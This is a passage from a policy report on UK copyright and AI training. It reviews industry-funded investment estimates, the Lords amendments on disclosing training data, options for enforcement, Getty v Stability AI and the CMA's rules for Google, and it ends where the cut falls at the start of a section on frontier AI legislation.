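A third study came from the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, through its UK Day One project. The government described the centre as independent, while news publishers grouped it with the allies of big technology firms. The study compared the path of AI investment in the UK and the EU with that in the United States. It "assumes removal of other capability constraints" on investment. That is a reasonable way to explore how much copyright might matter if ministers first fixed energy, computing capacity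 and other constraints, but it cannot show what a copyright exception would do while those problems remained. The EU is also an awkward example of restrictive copyright, because it has an exception for commercial text and data mining.

Lobbyists also have a newer European estimate. Biga, in a study for the Lisbon Council think tank with funding from Meta, estimated that the EU's opt-out would be worth €942 billion more by 2035 than a rule requiring licences for everything. The study gives no figure for the UK. Biga warned that changing the rules while firms are building models creates uncertainty and puts off investment. In Britain, that would be an argument for keeping the existing law.

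| Estimate | Who paid | What it compares | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe Economics: £0.8–1.8 billion less AI investment in 2025 | CCIA | An exception and no exception | Without one, investment that relies on mining stalls or falls by 40% |
| Public First: £220 billion less GDP in 2035 | Microsoft | A broad exception and licences for everything | Licensing delays new models and makes everyday AI tools worse |
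| Biga: €942 billion more EU GDP by 2035 | Meta | An opt-out and licences for everything | Universal licensing substantially slows AI development |

### The argument over the estimates

Three publishers' organisations commissioned the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum to review the three UK studies. The News Media Association's *Big Tech 'Fantasy Economics' Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law Will* (2026) reports the review's finding that none of the studies showed an exception would produce net growth. According to the review, all of them treated copyright as the main limit on AI while neglecting skills, energy, land and computing capacity, and none estimated the losses to the creative industries.

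In CCIA's *Oliver & Ohlbaum's attack on UK AI sector research* (2026), Matthew Sinclair replied that each study measured one effect and was never presented as a full appraisal, which was the government's job. This is a fair defence of Europe Economics, whose report states that it covers investment. It is a less convincing defence of Public First, which also recommended that the government adopt an exception quickly.

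Sinclair argued more convincingly that an exception need not end licensing. Every deal that the publishers' consultants cited involved at least one American organisation, and American developers sign these deals even though they claim fair use. The government's evidence partly supports the argument. In 2024, four American AI companies made about 14 major deals with content companies that have UK-based parents. Most of these deals seem to have covered private or restricted material, which a developer would still have to pay for under an exception.

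Some American AI companies have bought licences after being sued or to avoid a lawsuit. A clear British copyright exception would remove that motive for anything copied in Britain. Neither side estimated how much licensing income was at stake, though publishers and AI companies know the terms of their own deals.

Sinclair also argued that a British exception would not weaken the incentive to license, because developers can train on the same data elsewhere. This should reassure right holders, but it undermines the claim that the exception would attract large developers. If they can easily train elsewhere, British copyright law is not stopping them from building models. Britain would have to attract them with cheaper power, more chips or better staff.

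### Why the size of each sector does not settle it

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee compared the two industries. The creative industries contributed £124 billion in 2023 and employed 2.4 million people. The AI sector contributed about £12 billion in 2024 and employed around 86,000. The committee thought it "a poor bet" to put the creative industries at risk for speculative gains in AI.

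These figures measure the current size of the two sectors, not how much a new copyright law would change them. Only the part of the £124 billion that depends on controlling AI training is at risk, and the committee did not estimate it. The sectors also overlap. In 2024 IT, software and computer services, which include many AI firms, made up £62 billion of the creative industries' £146 billion.

Because the creative industries are much larger than the AI sector, a 1% fall in their output would cost about £1.2 billion on the committee's figures, and the AI sector would have to grow by about 10% to make up for it. That is plausible for a sector that doubled in a year, but the exception would have to cause the extra growth. The committee's other objection, that there is little evidence it would, is much stronger than the comparison of totals.

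### The firms an exception might have helped

The case for an exception is stronger for smaller British firms. Of the AI companies in a government study, 70% had fewer than ten employees. Many fine-tune an existing model for a specialised job, such as reading insurance claims. British universities, healthcare companies and scientific firms also build their own smaller models.

The government noted that small British AI firms may find it harder than large American companies to move their training abroad, though it wanted more evidence. A ten-person company can rent American servers by the hour, but it may not be able to afford a lawyer to confirm that this puts the copying outside UK law. Many small firms already work with licensed material or their own data, so a copyright exception would change little for them. The firms with the most to gain need large amounts of material from the open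 web and have to copy it in the UK.

Europe Economics assumed that drug companies, banks and law firms would keep their existing mining in Britain even without an exception, because their regulators, data and customers are there. It estimated the investment lost in these fields and in scientific research at about £210 million in 2025. This estimate is rough too, but probably a better guide than £220 billion to the scale of the problem for ordinary businesses. A narrow exception for research, or clearer rules on fine-tuning, could help many of these businesses without letting large developers copy the whole open web.

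### Using investment claims to write rules

In 2022 ministers had almost no figures to support their belief that a wide exception would attract developers. By March 2026 they had plenty, but most came from organisations with an interest in the answer. The government was right to use the commissioned surveys cautiously. In the survey for CCIA, 76% of respondents thought that the sector would probably reconsider whether Britain was competitive for AI investment if it did not match other countries' protections, but giving that answer did not commit them to anything.

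A company may still follow through on a threat to leave. In 2024 Meta cancelled the European release of one of its Llama models, blaming unpredictable regulation. Officials noted, however, that leading developers had not pulled their models out of the EU in response to its transparency rules. Companies may follow through over one rule but not another, so ministers need to ask about the particular rule and what it would cost to comply.

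Developers could also have been asked for more than a forecast. A developer that wanted an exception could have promised to build a British training site of a stated size by a stated date if Parliament passed one, and accepted a penalty for failing to do so. The impact assessment does not mention any such offer. Without one, right holders would have borne most of the risk. If the investment never arrived, Parliament could repeal the exception, but developers would keep the models already trained on right holders' work.

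## How much should developers disclose about their training data?

A developer cannot easily remove a novel's influence from a finished model, but it could at least tell the novelist that it had copied the book. Without that information, she has nothing to sue over and will struggle to sell a licence to a company that need not admit to using her work. Right holders who disagreed about opt-outs and collecting societies therefore mostly made the same first demand, that developers disclose what they had copied and how they had obtained it.

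In question 17 of its 2024 consultation, the UK Government asked whether developers should disclose the sources of their training material. It reported that more than 90% of those who answered agreed. They wanted disclosure to help them check whether developers had respected opt-outs, enforce copyright and sell licences, and some thought it would build public trust or reveal biases in a model. Most respondents came from the creative industries, but technology companies also supported more openness in principle. These companies wanted disclosure to be general and led by industry, while right holders wanted a legal duty and enough detail to act on.

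Under existing UK law, a court can order a developer to hand over documents once somebody has sued, so a right holder has to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether she has grounds for one. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer and crossbench peer, asked how anybody could enforce the law "if we cannot see how copyright is being transgressed".

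### Baroness Kidron's amendments

Baroness Kidron, a film director, had raised copyright during an earlier bill on digital markets. In January 2024 Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then in opposition, told the Lords she hoped that bill would "deliver that long-overdue copyright protection that we all seek". Sixteen months later Jones, by then a minister, asked peers to drop Kidron's amendments.

The new fight was over the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt with subjects such as digital identity checks and a register of underground pipes and cables. The government had put nothing in it about AI or copyright. In January 2025 Kidron proposed clauses covering web crawlers and general-purpose AI models that had many users in the UK or were aimed at them. As HSF Kramer (2025) explains, their operators would have had to:

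- comply with UK copyright law wherever the training took place;
- name their crawlers, state the purpose of each, and say who received the data;
- run separate crawlers for search, training and retrieval, so that a website could refuse one without disappearing from search results;
- disclose the web addresses they had visited, where their data came from, and enough information to identify individual works, with monthly updates.

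The duty to separate crawlers would have helped photographers who leave their sites open to AI training because they need clients to find them on Google. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, would also have enforced these rules. The News Media Association told MPs that the clauses would make existing copyright law enforceable.

The Lords passed the clauses by 145 votes to 126, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), though the formal vote was on a linked amendment about the Commissioner's annual report. Lord Vallance, the science minister, said the clauses were unnecessary because the government's proposals would not stop a copyright owner from taking action. MPs removed them, and the bill then went back and forth between the two Houses for a month.

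| Lords vote in 2025 | What peers backed | For and against | Response of MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | The clauses above | 145 to 126 | Removed them |
| 12 May | Amendment 49B: disclosure regulations within 12 months of the Act, with fines | 272 to 125 | Rejected it, 297 to 168 |
| 19 May | Amendment 49D: disclosure regulations within six months of the government's own report | 289 to 118 | Rejected it, 195 to 124 |
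| 2 June | Amendment 49F: a statement and a draft bill within three months of that report | 242 to 116 | Rejected it, 317 to 185 |
| 4 June | Amendment 49F again | 221 to 116 | Rejected it and made an offer |

The Lords figures are the official ones from UK Parliament. The Commons figures are from Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025) and that site's pages on the later votes.

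Kidron conceded a good deal in successive votes, but hardly anything on how much detail developers should disclose. The House of Lords' *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Reason* contains the texts of the amendments. Amendment 49B would have required developers to give copyright owners a way to identify every work of theirs that went into a model. Amendment 49D replaced the list of things to publish with a call for "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" that would let owners identify the use of their works and how developers had obtained them. It also left ministers to decide whether to enforce the rules. Amendment 49F would have placed no duty on developers and only required the government to publish a draft bill, which Parliament could have changed or ignored.

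### Why the Commons refused

MPs' only official reason for rejecting Lords amendments 49B and 49D was that each "would involve charges on public funds". The House of Commons claims the final say over public spending, known as financial privilege, so MPs can reject a Lords amendment that would cost public money without giving any other reason.

Cost was not really the obstacle to these amendments. Before the debate on 22 May, the Deputy Speaker told MPs that if they accepted amendment 49D, the Commons would simply record that it had waived its financial privilege. Mainly to answer the objection about cost, Kidron had tied that amendment to a report the government already planned to write, according to Complete Music Update (2025). When MPs rejected amendment 49F, their stated reason was that the proposed statement was "unnecessary" (Parallel Parliament).

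Chris Bryant, then minister for data protection, made the government's case in the debate on 14 May. He argued that disclosure, licensing, technical standards and enforcement depended on one another and that Parliament should settle them together. He also said amendment 49B would do nothing for creators that day, or for months afterwards (Westminster Brief has the debate). That was true, but it applied even more to the government's plan, which set no date for legislation. Amendment 49B would have required ministers to lay draft regulations by June 2026, and amendment 49D by September 2026. By December 2026 the government had produced neither regulations nor a draft bill.

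On 22 May Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told MPs that amendment 49D "does not include powers of enforcement", but it allowed the regulations to provide for enforcement without requiring it. He had a better point about the breadth of the power, since a later minister could have used it to write quite different rules. But eight days earlier MPs had rejected amendment 49B, which was more specific and included fines. Kidron complained that ministers found one version too comprehensive and the next not comprehensive enough.

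Baroness Jones asked what peers would say to the 11,500 people who had responded to the consultation if Parliament decided the outcome before ministers had considered their views. Kidron replied that most of them would be very happy, and the answers to question 17 support her claim. Jones had a stronger argument about the technical working groups that Kyle had promised, because nobody had yet agreed how detailed disclosure should be. But Amendment 49D allowed for that, because its time limit would start only when the government published its report.

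Bryant warned on 10 June that further delay could cost Britain its data adequacy decision, under which the EU lets personal data flow freely to the UK. That was a good reason to finish the bill quickly, but not to prefer the government's text, since MPs could also have ended the delay by accepting Kidron's. Bryant also pointed out that under the 1988 Act copyright owners, not the government, are responsible for bringing infringement claims. Leaving enforcement to owners strengthens their case for getting the information they need to do it.

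### What sections 135 and 136 required

The Lords did get something for their persistence. In Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), Kyle says he regrets having named a preferred option during the consultation, and that he no longer thinks an opt-out could bring the two sides together. This was ten months before the government formally dropped it. Ministers had already offered to publish an economic impact assessment and a report within 12 months. On 10 June, after the last Lords defeat, Bryant confirmed three more concessions and presented them as an answer to peers, so this is a documented effect of the campaign:

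- The government would publish both documents within nine months.
- The report would also cover models trained abroad and the enforcement of any new rules.
- Ministers would make a progress statement to Parliament within six months.

These commitments became sections 135 and 136 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which cover the impact assessment and the report respectively. Section 136 required ministers to "consider, and make proposals" about several subjects, including what developers should disclose about the copyright works they use and how they get access to them. It did not require ministers to legislate.

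Kidron had promised to accept whatever the Commons decided after the vote of 4 June, but Lord Berkeley tried one more amendment on 11 June. Lord Freyberg, another crossbencher, supported him and called transparency "the precondition for accountability" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)). He also cited as a precedent the information that businesses must already give collecting societies about the copyright works they use. The comparison is helpful but not exact. A radio station reports the songs it has played because it accepts that it owes royalties, whereas many AI developers dispute that they owe any.

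The Lords agreed to the government's version that day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Bill requiring inquiry into use of copyright works*. The Act passed on 19 June 2025, which started the nine-month deadline for the report, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. Ministers published the report on the last day allowed, and in it they promised best practice on disclosure.

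Freyberg's phrase is close to Bovens's view that transparency is necessary for accountability but not enough. Rachael Maskell, a Labour MP, told Kyle in the Commons on 22 May that accountability was "the missing element in the Lords amendment". Amendment 49B had gone further towards accountability, because it would have allowed fines for developers that failed to disclose.

### What a novelist could learn

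Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer has trained an AI model on her second book, which she has never licensed for that use. The whole book is on a pirate site, and the first chapter is on her publisher's website. How much she could find out depends on how much the law requires the developer to disclose.

| Level of detail | What the developer provides | What the novelist learns |
|---|---|---|
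| General summary | The kinds of material used and roughly where it came from | The model trained on novels, but not whether hers was one |
| Datasets and domains | The names of collections and websites | The developer used a collection of pirated books, or crawled her publisher's site |
| Individual works | A searchable list of works and the source of each | The developer copied her second book from the pirate site |
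| Two tiers | Names of datasets for everybody, and an answer about particular works on request | The same as from a full list, if she asks and the developer searches properly |

A general summary of training data is no use to a copyright holder in court. It might help a company choosing between two models, or an MP who wants to know whether a developer pays for any of its data.

She can learn much more from a list of datasets, depending on the dataset. If the list names a collection of 200,000 books whose contents have been published, she can look herself up. She would learn almost nothing from the name of a web crawl that covers billions of pages. A list of domains would show that the developer had visited her publisher's site, but not whether it had copied the page with her chapter on it.

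Some right holders wanted disclosure of every work. The News Media Association asked for file names, the name of the publisher whose site the developer had scraped, and digital object identifiers, which are permanent codes for articles and other documents. These details suit newspapers and academic publishers, which label their material carefully. A pirated ebook might have a meaningless file name and no author listed, so a novelist could search a list of ten billion entries and miss her own book.

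Supporters of a two-tier scheme compared it to a subject access request, which people can use under data protection law to find out what an organisation holds about them. The novelist would send the developer her book and ask whether it was in the training data. The developer could then search for passages of her text, whatever the pirate had called the file. But she would have to trust the answer, and a developer has an obvious reason not to look very hard, so somebody independent would need the power to check.

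The two-tier scheme seems the most promising of the four, partly because developers would not have to publish an enormous list that few people would read. The government's working group on transparency, which met in late 2025, did not agree on a level of detail. Some participants, particularly from the creative industries, suggested that developers keep detailed records for right holders to consult when needed. Others thought even this too burdensome, especially for small firms.

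### The EU, California and the Lords committee

California's Generative Artificial Intelligence: Training Data Transparency Act came into force in January 2026. Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites, naming the sources and owners and saying whether the data includes copyrighted material and whether they bought or licensed the data. The Act imposes no specific duties about crawlers. The required disclosure is a general summary with some features of a dataset list. It might tell the novelist that a model's data included copyrighted books, but she had probably assumed that already.

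The EU asks for more. Under Article 53(1)(d) of its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training material. It should help right holders enforce their rights but need not go through the data work by work. The European Commission's AI Office published a template for these summaries on 24 July 2025, shortly before the duty took effect. Providers have to state:

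- the types of data, such as text or images, with their size, languages and dates of acquisition;
- the main datasets that third parties offer for free, with a link or identifier and a description of any large one;
- the crawlers they used, what each was for, and what kind of content it collected;
- whether they used data from their own customers or data generated by AI;
- how they dealt with opt-outs and removed illegal content.

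This is disclosure at the level of datasets. The list of free datasets is the important item for the novelist because it covers collections whose publishers did not have the right to share them. A developer that trained on a large free archive of pirated books should therefore have to name it, and she could then try to find out whether it included her book. But providers can leave out information that would compromise their trade secrets, so how much they disclose depends a lot on how broadly they interpret that term.

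The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee proposed that large developers explain to regulators what data they had acquired and how they had used it (SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026)). The committee thought creators needed this information to enforce their rights and regulators needed it to assess risks. A regulator could see far more detail than a developer would be willing to publish, but the novelist would learn nothing unless the regulator could answer her questions. The proposal would work well with a two-tier scheme, because the regulator could check what developers told the novelist.

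There is still little evidence on how well the foreign rules work. Many creative-industry respondents expected the EU system to be ineffective, but they were writing before the final template existed. Participants in the government's working group acknowledged that the system was still at an early stage, and some were concerned about it. By March 2026 the EU was already reviewing its rules. The UK government thought that foreign requirements were starting to make developers' disclosures more consistent. Consistent summaries are easier to compare, but they would not necessarily help anyone bring a claim.

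Anyone in Britain can already read what developers publish under the EU and California rules. A British law requiring only a general summary would therefore add very little for right holders, and even an exact copy of the EU template might mostly repeat public information. Britain would gain more from giving right holders answers about individual works, but this would create extra costs for developers, several of which wanted the UK to stay close to the EU.

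### Cost, secrecy and small firms

Developers large and small told the government that listing every work would be difficult and expensive. A web page can contain an article, three photographs and a chart, each with a different owner. There is no register of copyright works that developers can check, file labels are unreliable, and developers discard some of what they collect. The Startup Coalition said that software could not identify works accurately enough, so people would have to help.

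Identifying every work in a training dataset could be a serious burden. If a developer has a billion documents and software identifies the works in all but one in a thousand, people would have to check the remaining million. At a minute each, that would take roughly 17,000 hours, or about ten years of work for one employee. A ten-person company could not afford that, although Google could.

Right holders replied that developers must already know what they trained on. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, gave this some support, saying that documentation is not an undue burden with the right tools and that well-documented datasets are the most downloaded. But its evidence was about describing datasets, which is much easier than identifying a billion works.

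The objection about cost is strong against a full public catalogue and much weaker against a two-tier scheme. A developer would have to record where each file came from and keep a searchable copy or index, but it would not have to work out who owned anything until an owner asked. If 10,000 owners asked in a year and each request took ten minutes of staff time, one person could handle them all. Many requests would need no human help. A company that has deleted its training data would find this harder, so the scheme would need the record-keeping duty that UK Music wanted.

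The other main objection was that disclosure would expose confidential information. Google argued that the EU's requirements might force developers to reveal trade secrets, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. UK Interactive Entertainment, which represents video games companies, worried about breaking confidentiality agreements. Competitors could certainly learn something from a full list of a developer's training data, but they would learn little if the developer privately told a novelist that her book was in it. Even if a large publisher asked about its whole catalogue, the answers would cover only its own books.

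Amendments 49B and 49D would have let ministers write lighter rules for small companies, or different rules for companies registered in the UK. The Startup Coalition's fear that new entrants would leave the market is therefore a reason to set a threshold rather than exempt everybody. Ministers could also start with the developers of the largest models, as the Lords committee suggested.

techUK's concern was that disclosure rules would discourage international companies from investing in Britain. The government made a similar point in May 2026 when it responded to the Lords committee, saying that the rules might push AI training overseas. Most of the training it had in mind already takes place overseas. Moving would not help a developer escape a market-access rule, like the EU's or the one in Kidron's amendments, but it could stop offering its models in Britain. That is a more realistic risk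 for a medium-sized market than for the EU, though it should be small if the British rule asks for little beyond what developers already prepare for other countries.

### The position after the August 2026 petition response

The campaign for a legal duty continued after the March 2026 report. Some lawmakers brought forward another bill that year, and a supporter said it would require "basic transparency" without regulating AI models themselves, according to Pinsent Masons. The Competition and Markets Authority was separately consulting on requiring Google alone to explain how its AI search results use publishers' content.

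Phelan's petition asked for disclosure detailed enough for creators to identify their work, enforce their rights and negotiate licences, which would require at least a two-tier scheme. In late August it was far short of the 100,000 signatures needed for Parliament to consider a debate, and was due to close on 29 October. Ministers replied that they would consider the proposed duty in their review of creator control, but that any requirement would have to be useful in practice as well as "workable and proportionate".

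The government had not said what level of detail it thought would meet that test, although the working group had discussed the question nine months earlier. The government also gave no date for finishing the review.

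## Who would enforce the rules?

Any disclosure rule needs somebody to check that developers obey it, and in Britain nobody has that job. Copyright is a private right, which its owners enforce by suing. The UK Government acknowledged in its March 2026 report that no UK regulator has a role in enforcing copyright, and explained why five existing bodies could not simply take on the task:

| Body | Remit | Relevant powers | What it lacks |
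|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual Property Office | Copyright policy | Light-touch standards for collecting societies | Any power over AI developers |
| Copyright Tribunal | Disputes over the terms of licences | Can rule between right holders and people who want to use their work | Cannot consider infringement |
| Information Commissioner | Data protection | Can regulate some ways of gathering data | A role in copyright and AI, and funding for one |
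| Ofcom | Communications and online safety | Enforces the Online Safety Act | Copyright is outside its remit, so it would need a new law and more money |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition, including digital markets | Can set rules for individual firms with great market power | Cannot regulate a whole sector |

The Information Commissioner came closest to being chosen to enforce the rules, because clauses the Lords passed in January 2025 would have put that office in charge of rules on crawlers and training data. The police already have a small role, since copying for commercial gain can be a crime and the City of London Police run a unit that investigates online infringement. But a prosecutor would have to show that a developer had copied the work in Britain, and the best-known civil claim failed on that point.

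### The decision not to appoint a regulator

Ministers considered giving a body the power to oversee a code of practice for developers and punish those that broke it. In March 2026 they decided against creating a new regulator or giving these duties to an existing one. They said either option would cost a lot and make regulation more complicated. They also pointed out that developers offering general-purpose models in the EU must already follow its transparency rules.

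Among right holders, the News Media Association and the Professional Publishers Association (PPA), which represents magazine publishers, had asked for a regulator that could fine developers for failing to disclose their training data. Twelve days before the decision, the Lords committee had also told ministers to choose a regulator.

The objection about cost is hard to assess because the March report did not estimate the cost. If the rules covered only the largest developers, as the committee proposed, a regulator would supervise a handful of companies and could charge them a fee. The EU's rules may make a separate British summary of training data redundant, but EU officials have no duty to find out for a British novelist whether a developer copied her book.

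Ministers could fairly say that a regulator would have had nothing to enforce, since they had created no new duties. Until they do, developers will face no penalty for ignoring the government's best practice.

The government also maintained that the existing system works, citing a US Chamber of Commerce ranking that puts Britain second in the world for enforcing intellectual property. That ranking is weak evidence about AI because it covers intellectual property in general, and a pirated film or a counterfeit handbag is much easier to spot than a photograph in a training set. In the online survey, 41% of respondents said current rules on liability for AI output did not let right holders enforce copyright effectively, and 3% said they did. The survey is also weak evidence, because the rest left the question blank.

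### Enforcement by lawsuit

If a Leeds estate agent put the photographer's flood picture on its website without asking, she could take a screenshot and go to the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court's small claims track, which handles cases worth up to £10,000. She would not need a lawyer and would risk very little in costs.

Someone who accused an AI developer of copying her picture would have no screenshot to prove it. She would have to show that copyright protects the picture, that she owns it, and that the developer copied it in the UK. The developer has nearly all the evidence of whether and where it copied the picture, such as its download logs and server records, and doesn't have to hand it over until she sues.

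Getty had far more money than she does, and it had clues. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with imitation watermarks from iStock, one of Getty's picture agencies, according to New Law Journal's *NLJ this week*. But Getty did not know where Stability had done the copying. *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims*, by Stability's law firm Bird & Bird, explains that Getty had to infer that Stability had probably downloaded the images in the UK, since it was registered and employed developers there. In 2023 this argument was enough to defeat Stability's attempt to end the claim before trial.

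It was not enough at trial, and Getty dropped its claims about both training and the model's output. In a letter of 20 June 2025, Getty attributed the decision to the oral evidence. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* reports that a separate claim over Getty's database rights then could not proceed because it depended on the others.

In December 2025 the High Court formally dismissed those claims. The judge recorded in the order that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest the court had ruled on them. Getty said it had spent millions of pounds on the case by then, but right holders still had no ruling on whether training a commercial model on unlicensed photographs in Britain infringes copyright.

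The remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported or dealt in an infringing copy, namely the model itself. Getty lost it in November 2025 because Stable Diffusion's weights contained no copies of works. The judge accepted that someone can import a model even though it is not a physical object, but she held that this happens only if people in the UK can download it, not if they merely use it on a foreign server. Getty won on its trade marks, though CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes this as a narrow success limited to old versions of the model.

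The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import claim because the point was new and lawyers could reasonably disagree about it. Getty argues that a model can be an "infringing copy" even if it never contained an actual copy, according to *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (Tobitt, 2025). It put its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, which prompted Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December.

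If Getty wins, right holders could challenge some models trained abroad on unlicensed work without having to show that the weights contain any of it. This would matter most for models that people download, such as Stable Diffusion. Many of the best-known models run on the developer's own servers, so unless the court also changes the ruling on importation, their developers could train them abroad and serve British users from there without infringing.

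### Would disclosure have won the case?

Getty said its experience showed the need for stronger transparency rules, and many right holders agree. Disclosure would have saved Getty a lot of money, but Getty probably still would not have won its claim about training. A list of the works Stability had copied would not have shown where the copying took place. If Stability had been required to say at the outset that it trained its model abroad, Getty could have dropped the claim in 2023.

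A right holder needs to know what a developer copied and where. The Leeds photographer could use the first fact to ask for a fee and the second to choose a court. If the copying happened in Virginia, she would have to sue under American law, as Getty is doing in a parallel case. Disclosure therefore helps her most if the copying happened in Britain or the developer wants to avoid a dispute. Developers say they train the largest models abroad, and if they do, right holders who want to rely on British law for those models would need it to cover copying done there.

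### Market-access rules

Under a market-access rule like the EU's, models would have to meet British conditions to be offered in Britain, as cars and medicines do, regardless of where the copying took place. The government accepted that Britain could have such a rule, but thought it would be complex to enforce and would probably need a regulator.

Enforcing the rules would be complex. Nobody can tell from a finished model which of its billions of training files were licensed, so the regulator would need the developer's records and some way to check that they were complete. It would also struggle to stop people in Britain downloading a model that a foreign developer had put online for free.

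The risk that developers would keep their models out of Britain depends on the condition:

- **Compliance with UK copyright law.** A developer that had trained on unlicensed work would have to buy licences after the event, train a new model without the work, or leave the market. Buying licences for billions of files may be impossible, and a company is unlikely to train a separate model for one medium-sized country.
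- **Disclosure.** Keeping records and answering right holders' questions would cost much less than training a new model, and the EU's transparency rules did not drive out the leading developers.

The case for a market-access rule on disclosure is therefore fairly good. A rule requiring foreign training to comply with British copyright law would be much riskier. If it went wrong, it would also hurt British firms that use AI tools but have no part in the dispute.

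### The rules for Google

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) holds one AI developer accountable for its use of other people's work. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 allows the CMA to give a firm "strategic market status" if it has substantial and entrenched market power and a strategically significant position in a digital activity. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for that firm.

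The CMA gave Google this status for its search engine on 10 October 2025. Publishers had complained that if they let Google list their pages in search results, they had too little say over whether it also used them in its AI. The CMA proposed a rule in January 2026 and imposed it on 3 June, as CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) sets out. Google must now:

- let publishers withhold the pages that its search crawler collects from AI features such as AI Overviews, and from the training and fine-tuning of its AI models;
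- not push publishers down the ordinary search results for doing so;
- explain how its AI uses their content, and give them figures on how users engage with it in AI search features;
- take reasonable steps to credit them clearly and accurately, with a way for users to reach the original page.

"Publisher" here means anyone who puts content on the web, so the rule covers the Leeds photographer as well as the *Financial Times*. She can stay in Google's search results while keeping her pictures out of its AI, which she could not do by blocking a crawler used for both. Most of the rule took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers keep individual pages out of AI search answers.

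The CMA can also check whether Google complies by demanding information, commissioning a report from an independent expert and investigating suspected breaches. Google must submit a compliance plan, then a report every six months for the first year. Each report must explain how Google avoided bypassing a publisher's refusal by getting the same content from another source. The photographer could not check that herself, because most copies of her pictures are on other people's websites.

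This is accountability in Bovens's sense, but it is very limited. The rule applies only to Google, not to other companies' crawlers. It does not require Google to list the works it trained on or pay for them. The CMA decided against an independent audit at the start, and against a special complaints process for publishers whose work Google credits wrongly, because Google's index covers several billion websites.

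Reactions to the CMA's plans were mixed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) argued that the draft proposals did not address the causes of Google's market power. The PPA welcomed the final rule but said that the CMA had not adopted some of its key recommendations. The British Copyright Council titled its response *Tender steps in the right direction*. The CMA has said that it may propose further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value" between Google and publishers. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) describes a second rule, added two weeks after the publisher rule, which requires Google to rank results by objective criteria, including in AI features.

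Google had called the reporting requirements burdensome and warned that they could divert resources from investment in the UK. But it did not withdraw its AI features, and according to Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, it will offer the new controls worldwide. This is evidence against the fear that any British rule will drive products away. However, an opt-out control is cheap compared with licensing a whole training set, and Google has a dominant search business in Britain to protect.

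The publisher rule came from competition law, and the CMA did not need the copyright consultations to make it. Some organisations, such as the News Media Association, gave evidence to both the CMA and the consultations. The CMA says it has the power to make Google provide "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information", and Kidron's amendment 49D uses the same phrase. She may well have taken it from the earlier bill on digital markets. If so, the influence ran from digital regulation to the copyright campaign.

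### Which minister is responsible?

While there is no regulator, a minister has to decide whether to propose one. The science and culture departments shared responsibility for the policy until the summer of 2026. In January, Ian Murray, then listed as a science minister, answered a question put to the culture department about regulating AI firms' use of copyright work (Parallel Parliament). In May, both departments' secretaries of state signed a joint letter to the Lords committee.

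Then the government reorganised its departments. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah addressed a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), to Kanishka Narayan, the new AI minister, at both the Cabinet Office and a new department for business, innovation, science and trade. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee from the Cabinet Office about the government's approach to AI regulation and did not mention copyright.

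In her letter of 13 October, Dinenage asked Murray, by then the minister for creative industries at the culture department, who was in charge. She also asked what the department was doing to get creators' interests into the government's AI strategy and how it was supporting collective licensing (House of Commons). She wanted answers by 30 October. There is no sign of a published reply, though Murray may have answered privately or late.

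The letter is good evidence that it was unclear to outsiders who was responsible, seven months after ministers had promised a programme of further work. It is weaker evidence that the work had stopped, since officials can carry on while ministers change. Still, it is hard to see who would have made a decision on disclosure that autumn. The problem may extend beyond copyright. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body co-ordinates them.

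### What is missing

To help right holders, none of the five bodies had the legal power to make an AI developer disclose what it had trained on, and only an Act of Parliament could give them that power. The CMA could ask Google more questions, but only about its conduct as a search engine with great market power.

Money probably matters less than ministers implied, because a regulator's budget would depend heavily on its design. A body that dealt with ten large developers and checked a sample of their answers to right holders would need far fewer staff than one that policed every company fine-tuning a model.

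There is less evidence that expertise is lacking. The CMA had to distinguish between training a model, fine-tuning it and having it retrieve web pages while answering. Its original proposal left out the fine-tuning of AI search features, but it changed the rule after publishers objected that Google could use their work that way instead. The government also has technical staff at the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but is not a regulator. A new enforcer would have to bring together copyright specialists and engineers, who work in different places, but this seems manageable.

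The remaining obstacle is political will. Ministers had genuine doubts about the evidence in March 2026, and their caution does not mean they were indifferent. But in 2025 they resisted every amendment that would have led to a regulator with power over training data, and in 2026 the main difficulty they cited was that no such regulator existed and one would cost money. Parliament could supply the powers and funding in a single short Act if ministers proposed it. They have not said what result of their review would persuade them to propose one.

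## How the copyright dispute affected plans for a UK law on frontier AI

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful AI models. Ministers had already spent 20 months failing to produce a law on the safety of those models when they decided, in March 2026, not to make anyone responsible for enforcing copyright against AI developers. By December 2026 the government had still not published a safety bill. For part of that time ministers reportedly planned to cover safety and copyright in the same bill, which is the most direct connection between the copyright dispute and the regulation of frontier developers.

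### From a short bill to a comprehensive one

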